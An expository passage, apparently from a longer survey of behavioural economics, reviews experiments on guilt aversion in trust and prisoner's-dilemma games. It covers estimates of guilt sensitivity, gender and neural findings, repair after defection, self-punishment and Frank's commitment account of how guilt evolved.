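A defector may well care most about the victim's opinion. In *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, Bracht and Regner (2011) varied whether the victim would find out about the defection. They had 384 students in Jena play Charness and Dufwenberg's die game, in which second players either keep the money or give up 4 units to roll the die. First players learned only their own payoff in one version, as in the original game, and also learned the second player's choice in the other.

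These are the shares of second players who rolled:

| Message from the second player | Choice hidden | Choice revealed |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 33% | 42% |
| Ready-made statement of intent | 56% | 69% |
| Free-form note | 56% | 65% |
| All | 49% | 58% |

Revealing the choice raised cooperation by about 10 percentage points. The effect stayed about the same size and was statistically significant after Bracht and Regner accounted for promises and second-order beliefs. This is consistent with guilt from blame, in which people dislike a victim concluding that the letdown was intentional.

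The hidden version did not remove blame entirely, which may be why the effect is modest. Suppose the first player thinks rolling and keeping the money are equally likely. Keeping always leaves the first player with nothing, while rolling does so only one time in six. A first player who gets nothing should therefore be about 86% sure that the second player kept the money. In Bracht and Regner's model, a selfish second player therefore already faces most of the blame they would get if the first player knew their choice. At that level of trust, revealing the choice makes blame only about 40% stronger as a deterrent.

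With no messages and the choice hidden, a third of second players still gave up 4 units, worth €3, for a stranger. They had made no promise, and if they had been selfish, the stranger could not have been certain of it. Some may have wanted credit, however. Most generous players' rolls succeeded and paid the first player 12 units, which proved that the second player had chosen to roll.

Bracht and Regner also measured guilt- and shame-proneness a week before the game. One questionnaire, used in half the sessions, separates feeling bad about a wrong from wanting to repair it. It measures the first by asking how people would feel after, for example, keeping extra change that a cashier gave them without noticing, or telling a lie that nobody discovered. Each additional point on this seven-point scale was associated with a rise in the chance of rolling of 9 percentage points when the choice was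 hidden and 13 when it was revealed. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether these two associations differ. Neither the wish to repair wrongs nor shame-proneness predicted cooperation.

This pattern is expected if anticipated guilt deters people from defecting. Someone who expects to feel bad about a wrong has a reason to avoid it, while a habit of making amends afterwards gives no special reason to. But the case against shame is weaker than it looks, because players hardly distinguished the two emotions. Their ratings of guilt and shame just after choosing had a correlation of 0.84.

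Players who had kept the money rated their guilt at 10.3 on average, on a scale from 5 to 25. Those who had rolled thought they would have felt 13.8 if they had kept it. The players who cooperated may have been the ones who would have felt guiltiest about keeping the money. They may also have overestimated how bad they would feel, or exaggerated it to justify giving up the money.

Once the victim knows, a wider audience may add little. Bracht and Regner describe a 2011 trust-game experiment by the economist Steven Tadelis, who kept second players' choices private, revealed them to the first player or announced them to everyone in the laboratory. Second players cooperated significantly less often when their choices were private, but equally often whether only the first player or the whole room knew. This would fit the results from the 20 countries, where being seen by strangers made almost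 no difference.

Shame may matter more when observers can identify a person. In *What's Behind Image?*, Regner (2021) used a game that combined features of the dictator and trust games, and varied whether players had an excuse for being selfish and who learned of their choices. Guilt-prone people gave more in the basic version, but guilt-proneness no longer explained giving once players had an excuse. Shame-prone people gave more when a third person learned of their choice and could identify them.

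How often people in a social dilemma would use ignorance as an excuse is less clear. Grossman and Hua cite two studies of willful ignorance in settings that involved trust, and neither found the usual effect. They do not know why, but people may find it harder to ignore the consequences for someone who has just trusted them than for a stranger who receives what is left. If so, dictator games exaggerate how easily people escape guilt toward a partner. People could still use the excuse in larger dilemmas such as overfishing, where nobody has to find out whom their catch deprives.

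## How large the guilt cost is and how it varies

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player with simple guilt cooperates with a fully trusting partner only if the player's guilt sensitivity, θ, is at least 2/3. Researchers can infer θ from how much money people give up to avoid letting a partner down.

### Estimating guilt sensitivity from choices

Nihonsugi, Numano and Haruno (2021), in *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences in Guilt Aversion*, used a trust game in which the second player chose between two pairs of payoffs. These were the payoffs in one trial, in yen:

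| Second player's choice | Second player gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 650 | 780 |
| **Defect** | 910 | 220 |

The partner thought the second player was 80% likely to cooperate. Defecting would cost the partner 560 yen, so the partner's disappointment would be 0.8 × 560, or 448 yen. Defecting is therefore worth 910 − 448θ yen to the second player, and cooperating is worth 650 yen. If guilt is the only motive besides money, the second player cooperates when θ is above 260/448, or about 0.58.

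A single choice shows only whether θ is above or below a threshold. If the partner had been 60% confident, the disappointment would have been 336 yen and the threshold about 0.77. Someone who cooperates at 80% but defects at 60% probably has a θ between the two thresholds. Each participant made 45 choices with different payoffs and expectations, which narrows the range further.

Guilt is not the only reason to cooperate in this trial. Defecting leaves the players 690 yen apart and cooperating leaves them 130 apart, so anyone who would pay about half a yen to remove a yen of inequality would cooperate without feeling any guilt. Nihonsugi and colleagues therefore chose trials in which guilt and inequality were almost uncorrelated. They then fitted a model in which the chance of cooperating depends on

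β₁ × (change in own payoff) + β₂ × (guilt avoided) + β₃ × (inequality avoided).

Dividing β₂ by β₁ expresses guilt in money and gives an estimate of θ. The published coefficients imply a θ of roughly 0.43 for the 52 people who played in a brain scanner and 0.30 for the 4,723 who played online. The online players gave inequality twice as much weight as guilt, at about 0.60. In the trial above, avoiding guilt would be worth about 135 yen to them and avoiding inequality about 335 yen, and only the second amount exceeds the 260 yen they would gain by defecting.

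Inequality may matter even more when players start from unequal positions. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) concludes that dislike of inequality was the dominant motive in a setting where initial inequality eroded cooperation.

### What Dutch people would pay to avoid guilt

Most estimates come from students, but *Measuring the Willingness to Pay to Avoid Guilt* (Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel, 2010) drew its participants from a representative panel of Dutch households. A proposer either accepted a fixed outcome or let a responder choose between two others, in which each player received between €0 and €50. Two other people made no decisions but gained or lost money depending on the choice. The researchers estimated how much responders would pay to avoid letting the proposer down by €1, which equals θ.

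They measured beliefs in two ways. One group of 1,078 responders made their choice and then stated what they thought the proposer expected. Another 540 saw the proposer's actual expectation before choosing. The estimates differed greatly:

| Method | Responders stated their beliefs | Responders saw the proposer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for false consensus | €1.43 | €0.56 |
| Corrected for false consensus | €0.39 | €0.79 |
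| Beliefs assumed to be in equilibrium | €0.66 | – |

The uncorrected figure of €1.43 attributes the whole association between choices and stated beliefs to guilt. The corrected model allows for the possibility that people who are more sensitive to guilt also believe that proposers expect more of them. This cuts the estimate by almost three-quarters, and the two groups no longer differ significantly. The equilibrium method replaces stated beliefs with the assumption that people's beliefs match how responders actually behave. This method gave a similar estimate, even though the stated beliefs did not fit that assumption.

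Bellemare and colleagues conclude that responders would pay between €0.40 and €0.80 on average, but the uncertainty is wider than this range. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about −€0.11 to €0.88 for the corrected estimate from stated beliefs and €0.20 to €1.39 for the estimate from disclosed beliefs. If the average θ is in this region, many people would be close to the threshold of 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma, so modest changes in the payoffs could determine whether guilt is enough to make them cooperate.

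The same θ would have little effect in a dictator game. Giving away €1 there reduces the recipient's disappointment by at most €1, so guilt alone motivates the gift only if θ is above 1. This is one reason guilt might have little effect on simple gifts but still support cooperation in a social dilemma, where defecting often costs the victim more than the defector gains.

The Dutch and Japanese estimates may also include ordinary concern for the partner's payoff. Both models calculate guilt by multiplying the partner's possible loss by how strongly the partner expected to avoid it, and neither has a separate term for altruism. A responder who gives up €10 to save the proposer €30 will therefore appear guilt-averse even if they ignore what the proposer expected. In the Japanese study, the partner's confidence was always between 60% and 100%, so much of the variation in guilt probably came from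 the payoffs. In Ellingsen and colleagues' dictator game, the sum to divide was fixed and only the expectation varied, and it had almost no effect. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that cultural differences might explain why their results differ from the Scandinavian ones, but the missing altruism term seems at least as likely an explanation.

One result favors guilt over general altruism as an explanation. Responders showed no significant willingness to pay to avoid letting down the two people who made no decisions, although those people had money at stake. The responders may have felt responsible only to the proposer, who had trusted them with the choice. In the Lyon experiment, however, about a quarter of second players responded to a bystander's expectations.

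### Differences between people and stakes

An average θ is a poor guide to how many people guilt would deter. If everyone had a θ of 0.6, nobody would reach a threshold of 2/3, but if half the population had a θ of 1.2 and the rest had none, half would. The Dutch data do not show which case is closer to the truth. The corrected model implies a standard deviation of about €2.40 around the average, so more than a third of people would pay to let the proposer down. That share is implausibly large, even though some people do enjoy exceeding low expectations, and the equilibrium model showed no significant variation.

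Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2018), in *Heterogeneous guilt sensitivities and incentive effects*, measured individuals' sensitivity to guilt in a dictator game at several levels of stakes. They found large differences between people. For 60% of decision-makers, sensitivity depended on the stakes. In this group, it fell on average as the stakes rose but stayed above zero at every level.

This is a problem for the standard model, in which multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change anyone's choice because the gain from defecting and the guilt both grow tenfold. If θ falls as stakes rise, someone who would not cheat a partner out of €5 might cheat them out of €500. Low stakes may also have inflated the Dutch estimates. The researchers paid out only 50 games in the first group and 25 in the second, so most responders could be generous without losing any money.

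### Guilt in games and guilt in questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure guilt-proneness with questionnaires such as the TOSCA-3, which asks people to imagine everyday mishaps and rate how they would react. Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2019), in *Guilt Aversion in Economics and Psychology*, compared TOSCA-3 scores with guilt sensitivity estimated from trust games and dictator games. The two measures correlated "well and significantly" in both games. This makes it less likely that the economic estimates reflect only altruism, although guilt-prone people may also be more altruistic.

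Other evidence supports this. After leaving the scanner, Nihonsugi and colleagues' participants rated how guilty they had felt about reducing their partner's expected payoff. Those with higher guilt coefficients gave higher ratings, though with 52 participants the correlation was only just significant (p = 0.045). *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* (Gong, Brazil and colleagues, 2019) links weaker guilt aversion to psychopathic traits, which include a lack of remorse.

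The measures are still not interchangeable. A questionnaire score has no monetary unit, so it cannot show whether someone's guilt would outweigh a particular gain. It also covers many kinds of wrongdoing, while θ measures only guilt over disappointing others' expectations. The two measures also seem to rank men and women differently.

### Men and women in three countries

Women tend to score higher than men on guilt questionnaires based on imagined scenarios, but in Nihonsugi and colleagues' games, men responded more strongly to guilt. The difference was barely significant among the 26 men and 26 women in the scanner (p = 0.046), but it reappeared among the 1,986 men and 2,737 women who played online, after the researchers accounted for personality, income and education. Women in the scanner group responded more strongly than men to inequality.

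Nihonsugi, Tanaka and Haruno (2022), in *Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom*, repeated the online game in two more countries and again found a significantly stronger response among men. Dividing their guilt coefficients by the coefficient for money gives these rough values of θ:

| Country | Men | Women | θ for men | θ for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 119 | 175 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
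| United Kingdom | 157 | 190 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

With these values, guilt alone would lead the average man, but not the average woman, to cooperate in the 910-yen trial. Men may not cooperate more overall, however, because women may cooperate to avoid inequality. Like the researchers' model, the conversion assumes that men and women care equally about their own payoff. If men chose more consistently than women, their guilt coefficient would be larger even with the same θ. But greater consistency would not explain the scanner results, because it should have raised men's inequality coefficient too.

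Nihonsugi and colleagues suggest that the gender difference may be universal, but three studies by overlapping teams using the same game are not enough to establish this. Bellemare and colleagues found no significant effect of gender, age, education or income on guilt sensitivity in the Netherlands. The Japanese, Korean and British participants were also led to believe they were seeing real partners' expectations, but the researchers had set these in advance. Anyone who suspected this had less reason to feel guilty, and men and women may not have been equally suspicious.

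The explanation for the difference is weaker still. In Japan and the United Kingdom, more conscientious men were more guilt-averse, which the researchers interpret as a sign that men rely more on social rules. In Korea, the relevant trait was neuroticism. But the personality questionnaire in Korea and the United Kingdom had only two questions per trait. In Japan, the model combining personality with social background explained essentially none of the individual variation in guilt aversion.

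### Guilt in the brain

If people weigh guilt against money, the two might produce different patterns of brain activity. Chang, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion*, looked for such patterns with 30 participants at the University of Arizona. Each participant first decided how much of $10 to invest with every other participant, and said how much they expected back. The experimenters multiplied the investments by four. Seventeen participants then returned and received real investments over 28 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round, they guessed how much the investor expected back, then decided how much to return.

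On average, players thought investors expected 44% of the multiplied sum, but returned 38%. The researchers compared rounds in which players returned exactly what they thought the investor expected with rounds in which they returned less. Several brain regions were more active when players matched the expectation, including the insula, a fold deep inside each side of the brain. When players returned less, there was more activity in regions associated with reward, including the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is in the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

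Players earned about $2 less when they matched expectations, so the insula could have been responding to lost money. But the difference in insula activity remained after the researchers adjusted for the amount returned. It was also larger in players who later said they would have felt guiltier if they had returned less. This is the study's most direct link with guilt, but it comes from 17 people and a one-tailed test with a p-value of 0.05.

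Inferring that people felt guilty from activity in the insula would be a reverse inference. Such an inference is weaker the less specific the region is to guilt, and the insula is also active during pain, disgust and anger, and when people reject unfair offers. Suppose it were active in 80% of situations that involve guilt and 40% of those that do not. If guilt seemed 50% likely beforehand, insula activity would raise that to only 67%. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their scans cannot distinguish guilt from empathy, since a player might match the investor's expectations because they feel the investor's disappointment in advance.

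Studying patients with brain damage gives better evidence that a region is necessary for a behavior. In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) had six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex play dictator, ultimatum and trust games. (In an ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing.) The patients gave less and were less trustworthy than the comparison group, and their estimated sensitivity to guilt in the model was lower. Their choices were not simply more random, and they had normal expectations of what others would do.

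"Guilt" in that model is Fehr and Schmidt's β, the dislike of being ahead, so the patients may have lost a concern for equality or for other people in general. Their selfishness is also hard to reconcile with the scans, in which the same region was more active when healthy people returned less. Chang and colleagues propose that damage there makes it harder to form accurate expectations. The patients' expectations were normal, which is evidence against this, although predicting what people will do is not quite the same as knowing what they expect of you. Nihonsugi and colleagues, however, found that activity in this region increased with the amount of guilt at stake, mainly in men. All three results could occur if the region helps to weigh any kind of value.

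Experiments can identify guilt more convincingly by changing who is responsible for a loss while keeping the loss the same. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, either the participant or a partner chose a lottery that affected them both. When the partner got a low payout, participants' happiness fell more if they had chosen the lottery themselves. Empathy would not explain the difference, because the partner lost just as much either way.

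## What people do after they have defected

People who defect despite expecting to feel guilty may try to repair the damage. In a repeated dilemma, the simplest repair is to cooperate in the next round.

Suppose Ann and Bob play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each copying the other's previous move. They cooperate until Ann defects once, which earns her 5 points and leaves Bob with 0. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while she copies his cooperation, so he gets 5 and she gets 0. They then keep taking turns exploiting each other and each average 2.5 points a round, instead of the 3 they would earn by both cooperating. Guilt can break this cycle if it makes Ann feel that she deserved Bob's defection. She will then cooperate instead of retaliating, and both will cooperate in the next round.

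However, the chance to make amends can also weaken the deterrent. A player with a fixed guilt cost, γ, of 2.5 will not defect on a cooperator, because 5 − 2.5 is less than the 3 points from cooperating. But if the player can remove the guilt with an apology that loses them half a point, defecting and then apologizing yields 4.5. Guilt then deters defection only if making amends loses the player more than the 2 points gained by defecting.

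### Guilt about an unrelated wrong

De Hooge (2008), in *Moral Emotions in Decision Making*, describes two experiments that Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au published in 2003. In the first, participants played 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which showed who tended to cooperate. Some then spent ten minutes writing about a recent event that had made them feel very guilty, while others wrote about an ordinary day. Everyone then played another 40 rounds. Among people who had tended to defect, those who had written about guilt cooperated more than those who had written about an ordinary day. Writing about guilt made no difference to people who had already tended to cooperate.

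Kjell and Thompson (2013), in *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour*, point out that the effect appeared only in the first 10 of the last 40 rounds, whereas people's original tendency to cooperate influenced their choices throughout.

In 2007, de Hooge, Marcel Zeelenberg and Seger Breugelmans tested both guilt and shame with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which players could cooperate partially. Each player had ten coins, worth 50 cents each if kept and €1 each to the other player if given away. Two players who kept everything would have €5 each, and two who gave everything would have €10 each. A player who kept everything while the other gave everything would have €15.

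A separate questionnaire about dividing points with a stranger classified 77 of the students as "proselfs", who mainly maximize their own outcome, and 49 as "prosocials", who prefer equal divisions and a high joint total. These are the average numbers of coins they gave away:

| Event described before the game | Proselfs | Prosocials |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary weekday | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Something they felt guilty about | 6.0 | 4.9 |
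| Something they felt ashamed of | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Guilt led proselfs to give 2.6 more coins, which cost them about €1.30 and earned their partners €2.60. No other difference from the ordinary-weekday group was significant.

Unpleasant feelings in general do not seem to have this effect. De Hooge also describes another one-shot game, in which Rob Nelissen and two colleagues found that recalling a time they felt guilty made proselfs more cooperative, while recalling a time they felt afraid made prosocials less cooperative.

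### Why mainly selfish people change

Ketelaar and Au suggested that proselfs treat guilt as information, a warning that their selfish strategy will leave them worse off later. Prosocials, who already cooperate, have no such strategy to reconsider. De Hooge prefers the explanation that prosocials always have the goal of cooperating in mind, so guilt cannot activate it further.

A lack of room to improve cannot explain the result for prosocials either, because those who described an ordinary weekday kept nearly half their coins and gave less than proselfs who had written about guilt. The difference between the two types may be less clear than it looks, because only 15 prosocials wrote about guilt, too few to detect a modest effect.

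A second experiment by de Hooge's team gave a more puzzling result for prosocials. After the same writing task, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to do things such as comfort someone who was upset. Guilt raised the average rating from 5.3 to 6.4 among proselfs but lowered it from 6.7 to 6.1 among prosocials. De Hooge counts only the rise as significant, but the evidence for the fall was almost as strong (a t-statistic of 1.92, against 1.97 for the rise). Guilt may make the two types more alike instead of making everyone kinder. The ratings also measured only stated wishes, which participants did not have to act on.

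The contrast with shame is also open to question. De Hooge's explanation is that shame makes people want to withdraw, which has no obvious link with giving away coins. But in the second experiment, people who wrote about shame felt nearly as guilty as those who wrote about guilt (5.1 compared with 6.1 out of 10). If guilt makes proselfs more helpful, the proselfs who wrote about shame should have become at least somewhat more helpful, and they did not. De Hooge suggests that the strongest emotion may take priority.

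Alternatively, the memories may have mattered more than the emotions. People asked about guilt described events such as cheating on a partner or forgetting a friend's birthday, while those asked about shame described failing an exam or giving a bad presentation. Remembering that they hurt someone may well make people kinder in a way that remembering a failed exam does not.

### A failed replication

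Kjell and Thompson had 95 students in London write about guilt, joy or an ordinary day and then play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for lottery tickets. The students believed they were playing another person, but their opponent was a computer program that cooperated first and then copied their previous move. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they cooperated (p = 0.69), although prosocial students cooperated more than proself students.

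Kjell and Thompson suggest that the students, who had not played the game before, may have tried out moves at random in the early rounds, hiding a short-lived effect. Ketelaar and Au's participants had already practiced for 40 rounds. Kjell and Thompson also say the earlier findings may have been exaggerated or false.

The experiment had little chance of detecting an effect limited to selfish people. Its main test combined proselfs and prosocials, and there were only about 12 proselfs in each group. Even if guilt affected them as strongly as it did de Hooge's proselfs, comparing two groups of that size would detect the effect only about 40% of the time. The opponent's strategy also gave selfish players a reason to cooperate. A student who always cooperated would earn 20 tickets, compared with 12 for one who always defected, so there was less room for guilt to increase cooperation.

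Still, the positive experiments were small too, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Recalled guilt probably makes some selfish people more cooperative for a short time, but by less than the 2.6 coins found in de Hooge's game.

### Guilt about the defection itself

De Hooge calls an emotion endogenous if it comes from the situation in which a person is deciding, and exogenous if it comes from an unrelated event. Guilt about having just defected on one's partner is endogenous. Guilt about an old wrong against someone else is exogenous, and being generous to a stranger does not repair that wrong. De Hooge nevertheless proposes that both kinds of guilt should encourage cooperation, because when the victim is absent, the wish to mend the relationship with them becomes a wish to avoid damaging others.

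Guilt about an unrelated event may not affect behavior in the same way as guilt about the decision at hand, since the two kinds of shame differ. In four later experiments, de Hooge and colleagues found that shame made people more prosocial when it was relevant to their decision, but had no effect when it came from an unrelated event. Someone who has just looked bad in front of a partner can restore their image by being generous to that partner. Pulcu, Zahn and Elliott (2013), in *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, summarize earlier research as suggesting that guilt promotes altruism through repair while shame reduces it by increasing social distance. De Hooge and colleagues' results suggest that this account is too simple, and that experiments using unrelated memories can miss how an emotion affects behavior in the situation that caused it.

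Recalled guilt may also be stronger than guilt about defecting. In de Hooge's second experiment, people who wrote about guilt gave an average rating of 6.1 out of 10. In Miettinen and Suetens's prisoner's dilemma, players who had defected on a cooperator gave median ratings of only 1 or 2 out of 6. The scales differ, but the gap suggests that defectors in laboratory games rarely feel as guilty as people who have just spent ten minutes writing about the worst thing they did to a friend. A writing task can induce guilt in selfish people who would feel little after defecting. It therefore shows how guilt affects them, but that effect won't follow defection if defecting never makes them feel guilty.

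Ketelaar and Au's second experiment came closer to testing repair. Participants played two rounds of the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the offer, with a week between rounds. Those who felt guilty about making an unfair offer in the first round were more likely to make a generous one in the second. This effect lasted much longer than ten rounds of a game, perhaps because participants could still repay the person they had treated badly.

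But this experiment did not assign guilt at random, so those who felt guilty may already have been more considerate. An unfair proposer also has a selfish reason to offer more next time, since the other player might reject another low offer.

*Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it* reports similar behavior in a repeated dilemma about sharing electricity at home. Anger led people to retaliate and defect more, while guilt led them back to higher levels of cooperation. Prosocial and selfish people were equally angry to learn that others were using more electricity than they were, but prosocial people were less likely to retaliate. In Ann and Bob's problem too, cooperation can recover only if one player's guilt interrupts the exchange of defections.

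### Harm, responsibility and compensation

Experimenters can avoid relying on memories by staging a harm in the laboratory and varying the participant's part in it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, with 42 participants in a brain scanner. Each participant estimated numbers of dots with three other people. If anyone got it wrong, another person supposedly received an electric shock. The participant then chose how many tokens to give that person as compensation. The three others were working with the researchers, and the victim did not exist.

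The researchers varied harm through the strength of the shock, which had four levels. They varied responsibility through the number of people who had made a mistake, so that participants were most responsible when they alone were wrong. After the game, participants rated how guilty and ashamed they had felt about the different outcomes. The figures below are regression coefficients, so larger numbers mean stronger relationships within each row:

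| Relationship | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of harm on the emotion | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Effect of responsibility on the emotion | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Association of the emotion with compensation | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Harm and responsibility each increased both guilt and shame, but harm had more effect on guilt and responsibility had more effect on shame. Zhu and colleagues had predicted this from the theory that guilt evolved to stop people from undervaluing others, while shame evolved to protect people from being devalued by others. The result for shame may have a simpler explanation. Someone who is the only one of four people to misjudge the dots looks bad at the task, which could be embarrassing even if nobody received a shock.

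Participants felt both emotions about equally on average, and both were associated with more generous compensation, but the association was about twice as strong for guilt. Participants also gave more if they were prone to guilt, measured as a tendency to feel bad about their wrongs (a correlation of 0.39) or to want to repair them (0.33). The wish to repair wrongs did not predict cooperation in Bracht and Regner's trust game, where players had not yet done anything that needed repair.

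To explain how much participants gave, the researchers compared eight mathematical models. In the best one, the utility of giving D tokens is

−|κ × H/W + η − D|,

where H is the level of harm, W is the number of wrongdoers, κ is the person's sensitivity to the harm and η is a basic amount they would give regardless. Utility is highest when D equals κ × H/W + η, which is what the person thinks they owe. For example, someone with a κ of 2 and an η of 1 who alone caused the worst shock would give 9 tokens. If all four people had been wrong, the same person would give only 3.

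Dividing responsibility in this way does not hurt the victim if every wrongdoer pays a share. But if only one of four defectors feels guilty, the victim will get much less than if that person had acted alone. Guilt may therefore be less effective at repairing harm in large social dilemmas such as overfishing, where thousands of people share the blame.

The best model does not include the participant's own money, which seems to conflict with the idea that people weigh guilt against material gain. But participants had gained nothing from their mistakes, while a defector must give up some of what the defection earned to repay a partner, which may be harder. The experiment also measured guilt without controlling it directly, so something else, such as sympathy for a person in pain, could explain part of the link with compensation.

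### Repair at other people's expense

People who feel guilty may repay their victim with someone else's money. *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011) reports experiments in which guilt made people treat their victim better at the expense of others present, but not at their own expense. If Ann feels guilty about wronging Bob and then has to divide a bonus between herself, Bob and Carol, these results suggest that she will give Bob more and Carol less than she otherwise would, and keep about the same amount for herself.

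In a two-player game, a guilty person can be generous only at their own expense. De Hooge's proself participants gave up their own coins in the 2007 experiment, but there was no third person to bear the cost. Two-player experiments may therefore exaggerate how much guilty people are willing to sacrifice. They also cannot show whether cooperation increases across a whole group, since a favor to one member may come out of another's share. According to De Hooge, guilty people neglect third parties because they are preoccupied with the person they have hurt.

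### Self-punishment

When guilty people cannot compensate the victim, they may punish themselves instead. Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg demonstrated this in 2009 and named it the Dobby effect, after the house-elf in the Harry Potter books who hurts himself when he thinks he has done wrong. In one experiment, participants who believed their lack of effort had cost a partner money later imposed financial penalties on themselves. In a study of imagined situations, guilty people denied themselves pleasures.

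Self-punishment makes the wrongdoer worse off without returning anything to the victim. It could even hinder cooperation if it relieves the guilt that would otherwise have led the person to make amends. In a 2011 experiment by Brock Bastian and colleagues, people who had recalled excluding someone kept their hands in painfully cold water for longer, and the pain reduced their guilt. However, neither this experiment nor Nelissen and Zeelenberg's study of imagined situations compared guilt with other negative emotions, so people may sometimes use pain or self-denial to distract themselves from any bad feeling.

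Some people feel guilty when there is nothing to repair. Pulcu and colleagues describe survivor guilt, which comes from being better off than others, as when transplant patients feel guilty toward people still waiting for an organ. Survivor guilt is more common in people with major depression.

Self-punishment may be more useful when the victim can see it, because a wrongdoer who willingly suffers shows regret. This could make the victim more willing to forgive them and cooperate again.

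## How guilt could evolve through trust and apology

A wrongdoer who confesses, pays compensation or accepts punishment ends up worse off than one who keeps quiet. Someone who refuses to defect gives up whatever defection would have earned. Natural selection should therefore weaken guilt, unless guilt also benefits the people who feel it.

In *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, the philosophers Deem and Ramsey (2016) contrast guilt with unpleasant emotions such as fear, which have more obvious benefits. Guilt can cause lasting distress and social withdrawal, and it leads people to reveal offenses that others might never have discovered. Research suggests that jurors in mock trials are more likely to convict defendants who display guilt, but that convicted offenders who display it usually get lighter sentences. Showing guilt should therefore help someone caught in the act and hurt someone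 against whom there is little evidence.

### Felt costs and material payoffs

The guilt cost, γ, is an emotional cost that affects what people choose but does not take any points or money from them. Selection depends on material payoffs, such as food that helps people raise more children, or visible success that leads others to imitate them. A painful emotion can therefore spread if the choices it causes bring higher material payoffs.

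In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma used earlier, guilt lowers a player's payoff. A player who feels enough guilt to cooperate with everyone gets 3 points against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. A player without guilt defects and gets 5 and 1. If a population plays this game anonymously with random partners, people without guilt always earn more and will gradually replace the others. Guilt can survive only if it changes how other people treat those who feel it.

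### How a conscience can pay

Suppose Ann has $10 and Bob knows how to double it. If she gives him the money, he can return $12 and keep $8, or keep all $20. If she doesn't, she still has her $10 and he gets nothing. Without guilt, Bob would keep the $20. If keeping it would make him feel guilt equivalent to losing $15, the $20 would be worth only $5 to him, so he would return $12 and keep $8.

If Ann can tell whether Bob is prone to guilt, she gives him the money only if he is. Bob then earns $8 if he is prone to guilt and nothing if he isn't. A guilt-prone Bob would feel too guilty to take another $12, but Ann would not have given him the money if he weren't prone to guilt.

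This advantage disappears if Ann cannot tell guilt-prone people from guiltless ones. She then gives Bob the money only if she thinks at least five-sixths of people in his position are guilt-prone, since five-sixths of $12 is the $10 she started with. Otherwise, she keeps her money and both types earn nothing. If she gives it, Bob earns $8 if he is guilt-prone and $20 if he is guiltless. Guiltless people therefore become more common until trusting a stranger no longer pays.

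Guilt can be profitable even if Ann sometimes misjudges character. Suppose guilt-prone people always look trustworthy and guiltless people look trustworthy 30% of the time. If Ann trusts only those who look trustworthy, guiltless people earn an average of $6, less than the $8 that guilt-prone people earn. But Ann gains from trusting those who look trustworthy only if at least 60% of the population is guilt-prone. If guiltless people look trustworthy only 10% of the time, that threshold falls to a third. Guilt can therefore be profitable only once it is common enough for Ann to gain from trusting.

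### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Bob has what economists call a commitment problem, because he would benefit from binding himself now to a choice he will later want to avoid. Frank argued that emotions can bind people in this way. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that guilt restrains people when cheating would pay, while anger makes them punish cheats even when punishing leaves them worse off. In his 1987 paper *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank used blushing as an example. Blushing may give away a lie, but a reputation for blushing helps where people need to trust each other.

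Matthijs van Veelen argues in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (2021) that researchers have neglected this account because they rely too much on the prisoner's dilemma. Players in that game choose at the same time, so commitment problems arise less easily than in a trust game. Van Veelen also thinks that commitment explains why humans cooperate more than other primates do. Other primates live in similarly structured groups and meet the same partners repeatedly, but humans depend much more on joint plans whose benefits come later.

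Frank suggested two ways others might recognize a guilt-prone person. One is reputation, since people who resist temptation gain a good name and more offers to cooperate. The other is a sincere manner, shown in involuntary expressions that are hard to fake.

The main objection to the second explanation is that people can fake guilt. Unlike joy, fear or anger, guilt has no typical facial expression or posture. Deem and Ramsey also cite a study in which psychopathic prisoners were more successful than others at obtaining conditional release, although psychopathy predicts reoffending. This was probably because they could plan their appeals without guilt interfering. The study suggests that a convincing show of remorse can fool strangers, though neighbors who remember earlier apologies may be harder to fool.

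In *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt* (2022), Ramsey and Deem also object to the idea that guilt evolved through its effect on reputation. Observers can see that someone keeps agreements but not whether the motive is guilt, sympathy or fear, so a good reputation rewards all three equally. Keeping track of many people's reputations also takes mental abilities that probably evolved only in groups that already cooperated a great deal. The second objection is more serious for a theory of how guilt began. Guilt may still have earned people trust even if, as the first objection shows, other emotions could have done so too.

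Another criticism comes from *Emotions as strategic signals*, which argues that Frank's account depends on a version of "constrained maximization", an idea that the philosopher David Gauthier proposed and others have heavily criticized. Gauthier held that it can be rational for people to adopt a policy of cooperating with like-minded people and keep to it even when defecting would benefit them more. The trust game above does not need this assumption, because guilt changes Bob's preferences so that returning the money is his best choice when he makes it.

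### Selecting behavior rather than feelings

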